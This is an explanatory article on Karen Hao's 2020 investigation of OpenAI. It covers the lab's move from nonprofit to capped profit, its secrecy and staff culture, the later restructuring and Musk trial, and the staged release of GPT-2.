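# Karen Hao's 2020 investigation of OpenAI and its GPT-2 release

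## What the article claimed, and OpenAI's move from nonprofit to capped profit

On 17 February 2020, *MIT Technology Review* published Karen Hao's *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, a profile of the artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI. Hao had spent three days at the lab's office. She found "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses and how it operates" in private. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted that line the next day. Hao argued that the misalignment arose because competition and the need for money had eroded the lab's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration.

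In 2019, OpenAI was a San Francisco research lab with almost nothing to sell. Sam Altman was its chief executive, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever led its engineering and science, respectively. The lab had built a program that beat professional players of the video game Dota 2, a robot hand that could handle a Rubik's cube, and GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user supplies. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hao opened the profile with the staff's annual vote on when AGI would arrive, in which half the lab predicted 15 years or less.

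In Hao's account, the founders promised to work free of financial pressure, then found that the computing they wanted cost far more than donors would give. So they changed the lab's legal form to attract investors and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Hao accepted that OpenAI was short of money but disputed why it needed so much.

### The promises of December 2015

Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. The announcement, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), set the goal of advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders also promised to share their research, code and patents, according to *OpenAI under fire*, a DeepLearning.AI digest of Hao's profile. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", wording that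 MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted from OpenAI's website that week. Unlike the promise about money, the promise to distribute AI had a safety condition from the start, which became important later.

The launch also advertised $1 billion in commitments from Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Emails in OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) show that Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI published that post while Musk was suing it, and chose what to include. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* puts total cash donations at $137 million, about a seventh of the announced amount, with less than a third of the cash from Musk. The nonprofit also received computing credits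 and discounts worth $50 million or more from each of Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses.

### What the computing would cost

In February 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produced those ideas, and that massive clusters of machines "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and in an update to Musk he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. The update is one of the emails in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

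Sutskever gave a technical reason. Until recently, a large cluster could run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so a university lab could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to use hundreds of processors for one experiment. He estimated that this had increased the size of the smallest competitive cluster by a factor of 10 to 100.

A month later he proposed that OpenAI go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million in equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. After that, he wanted it to increase its hardware spending exponentially. He guessed that Google Brain, the rival he was comparing OpenAI with, had around 100,000 processors. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware.

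This supports Hao's report that the lab's leaders concluded in 2017 that a nonprofit could not pay for enough computing. OpenAI dates the realisation to early that year. Hao also reported the trend behind the worry. The computing power used for the field's leading results was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. At steady prices, a lab that spent $10 million to keep pace one year would need $115 million the next and $1.3 billion the year after. Sutskever expected hardware to speed up tenfold a year, which would have absorbed most of that growth, but he still planned for steeply rising bills.

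### The charter and the capped profit

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. In April the lab published its charter, a statement of principles under which OpenAI owes its primary duty to humanity. Brockman had used nearly the same words in an email to Musk on 31 January, writing that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity".

The charter commits OpenAI to spreading AGI's benefits widely and to long-term safety. It also commits the lab to cooperating with others and to staying at the front of the field, on the reasoning that a lab that lags has little influence. If another careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to AGI first, the lab promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. In the charter, OpenAI also expects to need substantial resources and to publish less because of safety and security concerns. The charter soon influenced decisions inside the lab as well,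 including how managers set pay.

In March 2019, OpenAI introduced OpenAI LP, a company it described as "a hybrid of a for-profit and nonprofit" and called "capped-profit." Investors and employees could hold stakes with a limited return, while the nonprofit kept control and had a claim on everything above the limit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. If that stake grew to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap has no effect on these investors unless their stake grows more than a hundredfold. *OpenAI under fire* recounts that critics of the arrangement called it a ploy to inflate expectations.

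At a public event that spring, an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. In the exchange, which opens AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024), Altman answered that the lab had never made any revenue and had "no current plans to make revenue". Investors had only a "soft promise" that OpenAI would one day build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to earn them a return.

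In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, about seven times what donors had given in cash since its founding. Altman had already told Musk the previous December that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

### Need or choice

According to Hao, Brockman replied that the new structure served the mission. She argued that lack of money explained only part of the pressure, and that the rest came from OpenAI's strategic decision to try to reach AGI before anyone else.

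The internal record mostly supports Hao's account on this. Being early was part of the idea before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AGI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. Sutskever's list of requirements from July 2017 starts with having the best AI results each year and ends with "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

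OpenAI was raising money to keep up with its competitors, not because it was about to run out of cash. In notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman estimated that the lab would need at most $150 million for 2018 and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018, three months before the capped-profit announcement, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years "even with aggressive growth".

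That doesn't make the choice a bad one, but this disagreement is harder to settle. If someone will build AGI fairly soon, it matters a great deal who does, and only the leading labs have any influence, then an OpenAI that stayed small and kept its promises would have failed at its mission. Musk told the others in January 2018 that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and they agreed that something had to change.

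The last premise is the weak point. Brockman said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well, a statement that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes against the company. If he meant it, a smaller lab working on safety, or on checking other people's systems, was at least worth considering. In his notes from November 2017, Brockman ranked three options, none of them a more modest OpenAI: a for-profit with the right control structure, a nonprofit with a lot of funding, or quitting to do their own thing.

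### Whether the openness was ever unconditional

The claim that OpenAI's ideals eroded implies that it once held them firmly. Documents that came out after the profile cast some doubt on whether it was ever firmly committed to openness.

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that the lab should "start being less open" as AI came nearer. He explained that the name OpenAI referred to everyone sharing in the benefits once AI existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". In the body of its March 2024 post, OpenAI ends its quotation from Sutskever's email at the word "science". In the version printed in Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No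 More Illusions About OpenAI*, the sentence goes on to say that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

Big Technology concludes that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one email, but the email does show that at least one founder expected full sharing to end and that another had no objection.

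Sutskever himself later gave evidence on the other side. When an interviewer asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said "Flat out, we were wrong", in a passage that downes.ca reproduces, and argued that open-sourcing makes no sense if AGI is going to be extremely potent. His description of the earlier approach as a mistake suggests that OpenAI changed its mind rather than carried out a plan.

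The two statements are consistent if the founders always planned to become less open as they neared AGI, then did so earlier than they had expected. But competition may well have caused them to do it earlier, which is much of what Hao claimed. The 2016 email refutes only a cruder version of her thesis, in which the founders believed in permanent openness until money corrupted them.

It also somewhat strengthens her point about the gap between public and private. Within a month of the launch, Musk and Sutskever agreed in private that the sharing would taper off. The public's only hint of this was the word "safely" until the charter appeared 28 months after the launch.

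### The nonprofit, from the 2017 talks to the 2026 trial

The promise about money had no such condition, and the later documents show a change of mind well before the public heard of it. Musk doubted the structure from the start, and suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would be better. In July 2017, 20 months before the capped-profit announcement, Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI should be a nonprofit until the end of the year and a for-profit from 2018. Also in 2017, Altman publicly explained the nonprofit form by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders," which Not For Private Gain's letter also quotes.

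The talks with Musk failed over control. By OpenAI's account, he wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and in September 2017 he had a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) registered for this plan. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk broke off the discussions within minutes. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

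Two passages from that autumn suggest that the prospect of financial gain, as well as the need for computers, influenced OpenAI's founders. In the 20 September email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and called this attitude wrong. In a private journal that Musk's lawyers obtained, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* notes that OpenAI's public rebuttal does not address that line.

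The rebuttal addresses the journal's most quoted entry, in which Brockman wrote that if he and Sutskever said they were committed to the nonprofit and became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI says they were weighing Musk's demand for such a commitment and declined to make it for this reason. The wording fits that explanation, but the public had no way of knowing that the commitment was in doubt. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that they should "try our best to remain a non-profit". His stated reason was to keep the moral high ground, which he called "our biggest tool".

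OpenAI later gave up the capped-profit structure too. It spent months on a plan to end the nonprofit's control, but O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in May 2025 that it had dropped that plan. The restructuring it completed that October removed the profit cap and turned the company into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit. The investor with $10 million now has no upper limit on returns, and the nonprofit has a large shareholding instead of a claim on everything above the cap. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the change, puts the shareholding at close to $200 billion.

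The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for letting the change go ahead. The new company had to adopt the charter, and its directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit can appoint and remove those directors, but as of September 2026 every member of its own board except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter testified that the safety committee he chairs had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. So some of the 2018 commitments still have legal force, but OpenAI has removed the limit on investors' returns, which was its main answer to its critics in 2019.

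Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, and *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had filed too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether his allegations were true, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), covered only the time limit. OpenAI's lawyer nevertheless said that the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". Musk said he would appeal.

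The trial's evidence is therefore more useful here than its result. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion. Altman and the company argued that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. Taken literally, the 2015 announcement supports them, since the founders wrote that OpenAI was a nonprofit and did not say for how long. Altman's 2017 remark about shareholders is harder to reconcile with that defence, because he used the word "ever".

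## Secrecy and staff culture inside OpenAI

Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office, starting on 7 August 2019. By the time *MIT Technology Review* ran the profile six months later, she had seen some of the lab's internal documents and done nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. Many of the current and former staff insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to talk or feared retaliation.

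If several insiders describe the same rule, or a document sets it out, the rule very probably existed. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how many employees minded it, because people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented people do. Readers of the profile also can't tell how many of the three dozen interviewees worked at OpenAI, or whether two anonymous remarks came from the same person. Hao's reporting on specific rules and projects therefore deserves more confidence than her general verdict, quoted by The Next Web, that the lab was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy".

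### What OpenAI let her see

Most details of how OpenAI handled Hao's visit come from *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about the company. *MIT Technology Review* ran an excerpt in May 2025 as *Inside the story that enraged OpenAI*. By her account, OpenAI kept her off some floors and out of some meetings, and chaperoned her at lunch. Jack Clark, who led the lab's policy work, warned employees on Slack about talking to her. The company also gave her photograph to its security staff.

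Many companies keep reporters away from unreleased work, so the closed floors don't prove much. The Slack warning and the photograph are harder to explain that way, because they limited whom Hao could talk to, not just what she could see. But she is the only witness cited for most of this, and by 2025 she had a difficult history with the company. According to The Nation (2025), OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after the profile, and its communications team later withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters for her book.

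The 2020 profile gave the general rule without these details. According to *OpenAI under fire*, it reported that OpenAI had kept some recent projects quiet, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidden them to talk to the press. The 2025 account gives a concrete example of that rule, but it comes from the same reporter.

### The research OpenAI kept quiet

This was a change from the lab's early years. In 2016 OpenAI had given everyone full access to Gym, its collection of simulated environments in which programs learn by trial and error.

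Hao called OpenAI's next project one of its biggest secrets. Her sources described a system trained on images, text and other data with massive computing resources, and saw it as the culmination of the lab's previous four years of research. A small team had started work, and other teams were expected to join. OpenAI's leaders barred interns from the all-company meeting where they announced the project. People familiar with the plan told Hao that the leaders considered it the most promising route to AGI.

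Excluding interns from a company-wide meeting is stronger evidence of a secretive culture than not telling the public about the project, since few labs announce projects that have barely begun. Outsiders could not check the description of the project at the time. GPT-3, the large model that OpenAI published three months after the profile, worked only with text.

The project fitted OpenAI's view of how to reach AGI. In one theory Hao described, researchers already have all the techniques they need and must work out how to scale and assemble them. In the other, they need an entirely new paradigm. She placed OpenAI almost exclusively in the first camp and wrote that most of its breakthroughs came from applying dramatically more computing power to ideas from other labs.

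If she was right, OpenAI had an unusual secret to protect. Its rivals already knew the methods, having invented many of them, but they might not have known how much improvement a given amount of computing would produce.

### What the scaling results were worth

OpenAI researchers published an answer in January 2020, a month before the profile. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models of different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director, gave guidance on the project.

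They found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. For a model with enough data that has trained until it stops improving, the relation is

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only represent the vocabulary) and $N_c$ is a constant of about $8.8 \times 10^{13}$.

Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, whatever the model's original size. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. At 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10%. At 3 billion, the loss is 2.19 and the typical probability is a little over 11%.

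*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Kaplan and colleagues' result as one of diminishing returns, with each doubling of model size lowering the loss by only a few percent. The result was valuable because the trends were regular. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them bending at the upper end, although they wrote that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. A lab could therefore train a series of small, cheap models, draw the curve, and estimate what a very expensive model would achieve before paying for it.

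GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the largest model in the study, or nearly seven doublings. At that size the formula gives a loss of 1.60 and a typical probability of 20%, double the starting figure. This only illustrates the formula, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on different data and ended training while the model was still improving. Larger models also did better on tasks people care about. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2% after seeing a few examples, clearly better than a version with 13 billion parameters. College applicants had averaged 57%.

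A competitor could also learn from the paper that there was little to gain from tuning a model's shape. When the researchers varied the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss barely changed. They estimated that a lab with ten times the computing power should build a model about five times larger and train it on less than twice the data. Later research favored putting more of the increase into data, but the advice to put most of it into size worked well enough for OpenAI to build GPT-3 on it.

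All of this mattered more to OpenAI than it would have to a richer lab. A published curve showing that more hardware reliably produces better models is most useful to the lab with the most hardware, and OpenAI had far less than Google.

### Safety or competitive advantage

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, it cited its charter's warning that it would publish less. In the same sentence of the charter, OpenAI also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

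The warning covers only safety and security, so it does not justify OpenAI keeping things secret because a competitor might use them. For research on scaling, though, the two motives are very hard to tell apart. Someone who feared a race to build dangerous AI and someone who feared losing to Google would both want to avoid convincing every large company that bigger models reliably work better.

Amodei's later account makes it more credible that safety motivated the work, but not that safety was a reason for secrecy. In a conversation with colleagues after he had left to co-found Anthropic, a rival lab, he said that OpenAI had scaled its models up because the smaller ones weren't smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. A colleague recalled that the scaling work belonged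 to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, because the team thought that forecasting AI trends would get people to take both the team and safety seriously. Amodei agreed. Both men now worked for a company that markets itself on safety, so they had some reason to remember it this way. Even if their account is accurate, a forecast meant to persuade outsiders has to be shared with them at some point.

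OpenAI did publish the scaling laws, including the exponents and the method, so its leaders can't have thought them too dangerous to share by January 2020. They evidently weren't determined to hide everything of commercial value either, which counts in OpenAI's favour.

OpenAI's handling of documents that posed no obvious danger is better evidence of its motives. From its founding, the company told the US tax authorities that any member of the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. OODA Loop's *OpenAI quietly scrapped a promise to disclose key documents to the public* reports that when WIRED asked for them, the company provided only a narrow financial statement and said its policy had changed. A spokesperson said that since 2022 OpenAI had followed industry standards, which did not include releasing additional internal documents.

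The dispute over OpenAI's economic research bears more directly on the charter, in which the company said it expected to share more policy research. WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had quit over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, the economic researcher Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that his team was "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI’s track record on AI safety stinks*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, dismissed the claims in an internal memo. If Cunningham was right, OpenAI was holding back work on AI's effects on society, which is close to the policy research described in the charter.

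Both episodes came years after Hao's visit, when OpenAI was a far larger business, so they can't show why its leaders kept a particular project quiet in 2019. But they make it hard to accept safety as the general explanation for the company's secrecy.

### Pay, identity and diversity

OpenAI also used its charter as a standard for employees. Hao wrote that the charter was so sacred that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it, and that Brockman recited it "like scripture". The Next Web highlighted her wording.

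Tying pay to the charter rewarded employees who took it seriously, which made sense if OpenAI's managers wanted the charter to restrain the company. But the charter's commitments to cooperate and to stay ahead can conflict, so an employee who wanted to slow down and one who wanted to speed up could both cite it. The manager who set their pay had to decide which of them was adhering to it, which made it risky for employees to interpret the charter differently from the leadership.

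Hao also reported that staff worked long hours and talked about their jobs through meals and social hours. She wrote that they treated AI research as an identity more than others in the field did. Her impression came from a short visit and some interviews, and the description would fit many start-ups. According to The Nation, her later book describes Sutskever twice burning a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligence at company retreats. The burnings may have been theatre, or a sign that he sincerely feared what the lab might build. They don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI's talk of danger was only marketing.

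Hao found very little diversity among OpenAI's staff. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* notes that she linked this to the homogeneity of academic computer science, where labs like OpenAI recruit. OpenAI's leaders agreed with at least part of this criticism. Amodei told Hao that he wanted "variation and diversity" in AGI safety research, but he may not have meant the same thing she did, since a team can try many technical approaches to safety and still consist of people with similar backgrounds.

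Hao asked Brockman how OpenAI would bring social and ethical perspectives into its technical work. He wondered how and when to "bake" them in, and said that trying to include everything from the beginning was unlikely to succeed. Inverse took this to mean that he saw ethics as a topping to add later. That reading is a bit harsh. His point was that a lab cannot anticipate every need at the start, which is probably true. But he did not say who would raise the missing perspectives later, and a uniform staff whose pay depended on a shared creed was not well placed to do it.

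### What employees may say

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from disparaging the company. Those who broke this clause or refused to accept it could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI announced that it would not enforce the clause, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

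Hao's sources had told her five years before the 2024 disclosure that they feared retaliation. The disclosure doesn't show that they faced the same clause, but it makes their fear more credible and helps justify her heavy use of anonymous sources.

That June, thirteen current and former researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have information about risks that no regulation requires them to release, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable. They said ordinary whistleblower protection would not help much because it covers illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns and a promise that companies would not retaliate by interfering with anyone's vested earnings.

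The habits Hao described seem to have outlasted that episode. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described the company after he left. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* summarized his account as depicting a "culture of secrecy" alongside brilliance and burnout.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models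 for dangerous abilities, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't judge this without seeing what the researchers sent. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a conversation about safety can break a rule on sensitive information, particularly if the company defines "sensitive" broadly. The effect on colleagues may be much the same whichever account is right, since they now have to guess which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired.

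In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors who would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their findings independently within a scope agreed with OpenAI, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This is far more access than Hao had in 2019, when Clark was warning staff about talking to her. However, an employee who thinks the agreed scope leaves out the real problem still has to decide whether to risk raising it with the assessors.

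## The GPT-2 staged release and the charge of publicity-seeking

Hao's profile also covered OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which the lab announced in February 2019 and did not fully release until November. OpenAI said it feared misuse, but many researchers thought it wanted attention. If they were right, the lab was presenting marketing as caution, which would be a clear example of the gap Hao described between its public ideals and its private conduct.

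### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To write an article, the model takes an opening from the user, picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

GPT-2's text was unusually coherent. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it generated a story in which an invented biologist, Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, explored the valley where they lived. But it also wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and admitted that it had hand-picked the samples it published.

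OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which lists fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing among the possible misuses. Because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", OpenAI withheld the trained model, the dataset and the training code. The same day, it published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

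Much of the press dropped these qualifications. The Verge attributed the judgement to OpenAI in its headline, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019), and The Next Web used the phrase "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's announcement does not call GPT-2 dangerous. The paraphrase has some basis, since a lab that withholds a model for fear of misuse must see some danger in releasing it, but it turned a tentative decision into a firm judgement. Readers of the headlines would also not have guessed that anyone could already download a small version of GPT-2.

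### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI published four versions of the model during 2019. It gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters in its first announcement, and used the slightly higher figures below in later posts. The last column shows how credible people found each version's text in a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University.

| Release | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
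|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | no score given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI began calling this a staged release only in May. In February it had not promised further versions, only a public discussion of the strategy in six months. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research. In it, a senior member of OpenAI, given the pseudonym Cameron, recalls a colleague pointing out in April that the lab was "nowhere near where we need to be" in research on the risks. OpenAI was evidently working out the method as it went along, which fits its description of the release as an experiment.

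### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them to the public. In an early Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples to imitate a disinformation operation, so the 72% figure measures what a human and the model could do together. In its August post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

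By November OpenAI was arguing that the full model scored only 0.19 points above the version already public, which made releasing it easier to justify. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but each release raises the baseline for the next, so a lab can reach a very capable model through steps that all look small. The full model scored 0.84 points above the version OpenAI had released in May.

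To test whether extremists could misuse GPT-2, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The resulting models could write propaganda for each. The study shows that an extremist group with some technical skill could have done this, but not whether any group wanted to or whether the propaganda would have persuaded anyone.

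OpenAI also built a detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text. It had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because most text online was written by people. If a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a site, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 95 of the machine's posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. About five in six of the posts it flagged would then be human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

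OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" did the most to shape GPT-2's later reputation. The lab had come across some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. For most of those nine months, the public had only the smaller models, so the finding is better evidence about them than about the one OpenAI had been most worried about.

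### Why researchers suspected a stunt

The way OpenAI announced GPT-2 helped critics argue that the lab was seeking publicity. It let journalists try the model before the announcement, under an embargo that made their stories appear on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote, in a post that The Next Web reproduced.

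According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw the staged release as a deliberate attempt to create hype, while people in AI policy were largely positive. Some of the policy people didn't think GPT-2 itself was especially risky but welcomed the release as a precedent, while the researchers were judging a claim about a model in their own field.

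The researchers had a point on that claim, because GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale. One of them joked on Twitter that the model was apparently dangerous now because its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The drop, from 18.3 to 17.5, was one of GPT-2's smaller gains. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model must use a whole passage to guess its last word, perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6, although accuracy rose only from 59% to 63%. Writing a fake news article also requires keeping track of a long passage.

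Shevlane points out that any lab holding back a model has to justify the decision by arguing that the model can do something new, which researchers hear as a claim to scientific credit. University researchers already resented how much credit company labs got for similar work, and OpenAI's switch to a capped-profit company the following month probably added to the resentment. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany who set out to copy the model, assumed at first that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed.

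### A rehearsal for later models

OpenAI defended the staged release as practice. Jack Clark said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that a field trying to build AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence".

In interviews with Shevlane, staff spoke more privately than in this public argument and described real worry, though most were looking back on a decision they had to defend. In 2018, colleagues who tried the model told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was generating fake stories about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus on a laptop in an airport and was startled by how good they had become.

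Cameron also said that withholding the model was partly symbolic. Progress was speeding up, Cameron argued, and labs would not be ready when it mattered unless they started changing how they published while it seemed like "a big joke". OpenAI had been fairly open about this, writing in February that it hoped the experiment would serve as a case study.

OpenAI was less open about its competitors. In January 2019, Cameron and others read a Google post that mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting application of a similar model. Cameron concluded that Google would release its work in the usual way and that OpenAI should act first: "We should try and frame this." So OpenAI did want attention before Google got it. That supports part of the critics' case, but it doesn't mean OpenAI's worry about misuse was a pretence, because a lab that hopes to change how a field publishes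 needs the field to notice it. The early access for journalists is harder to defend on those grounds, because OpenAI didn'textend it to the people whose habits it hoped to change.

### What happened when others copied GPT-2

The staged release could delay misuse only if nobody else published an equivalent model. OpenAI admitted in February that some researchers could reproduce its results, and said it hoped to limit how many would. Shevlane estimates that the computing cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which was an obstacle for a student but not for a company or a well-funded university group.

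Google lowered even that barrier by giving free cloud computing time on its own chips to several of the people copying GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, one of them, told Shevlane that Google wanted to advertise how much easier it was to train such models on its hardware than on NVIDIA's.

Leahy used about $43,000 worth of this free computing and some 200 hours of his vacation. In June 2019 he announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Clark called him and explained how propagandists might use the model, which made Leahy take the risk more seriously but did not persuade him to withhold it. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, then conceded that releasing this model would do little harm but argued that researchers needed a norm that let a cautious lab take its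 time. Leahy changed his mind at once and did not release the model, which later turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

Leahy's case is the best evidence that the rehearsal argument could persuade someone who had no obligation to OpenAI. It also shows how publicity could backfire. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", and that the mystique was part of the appeal of copying it.

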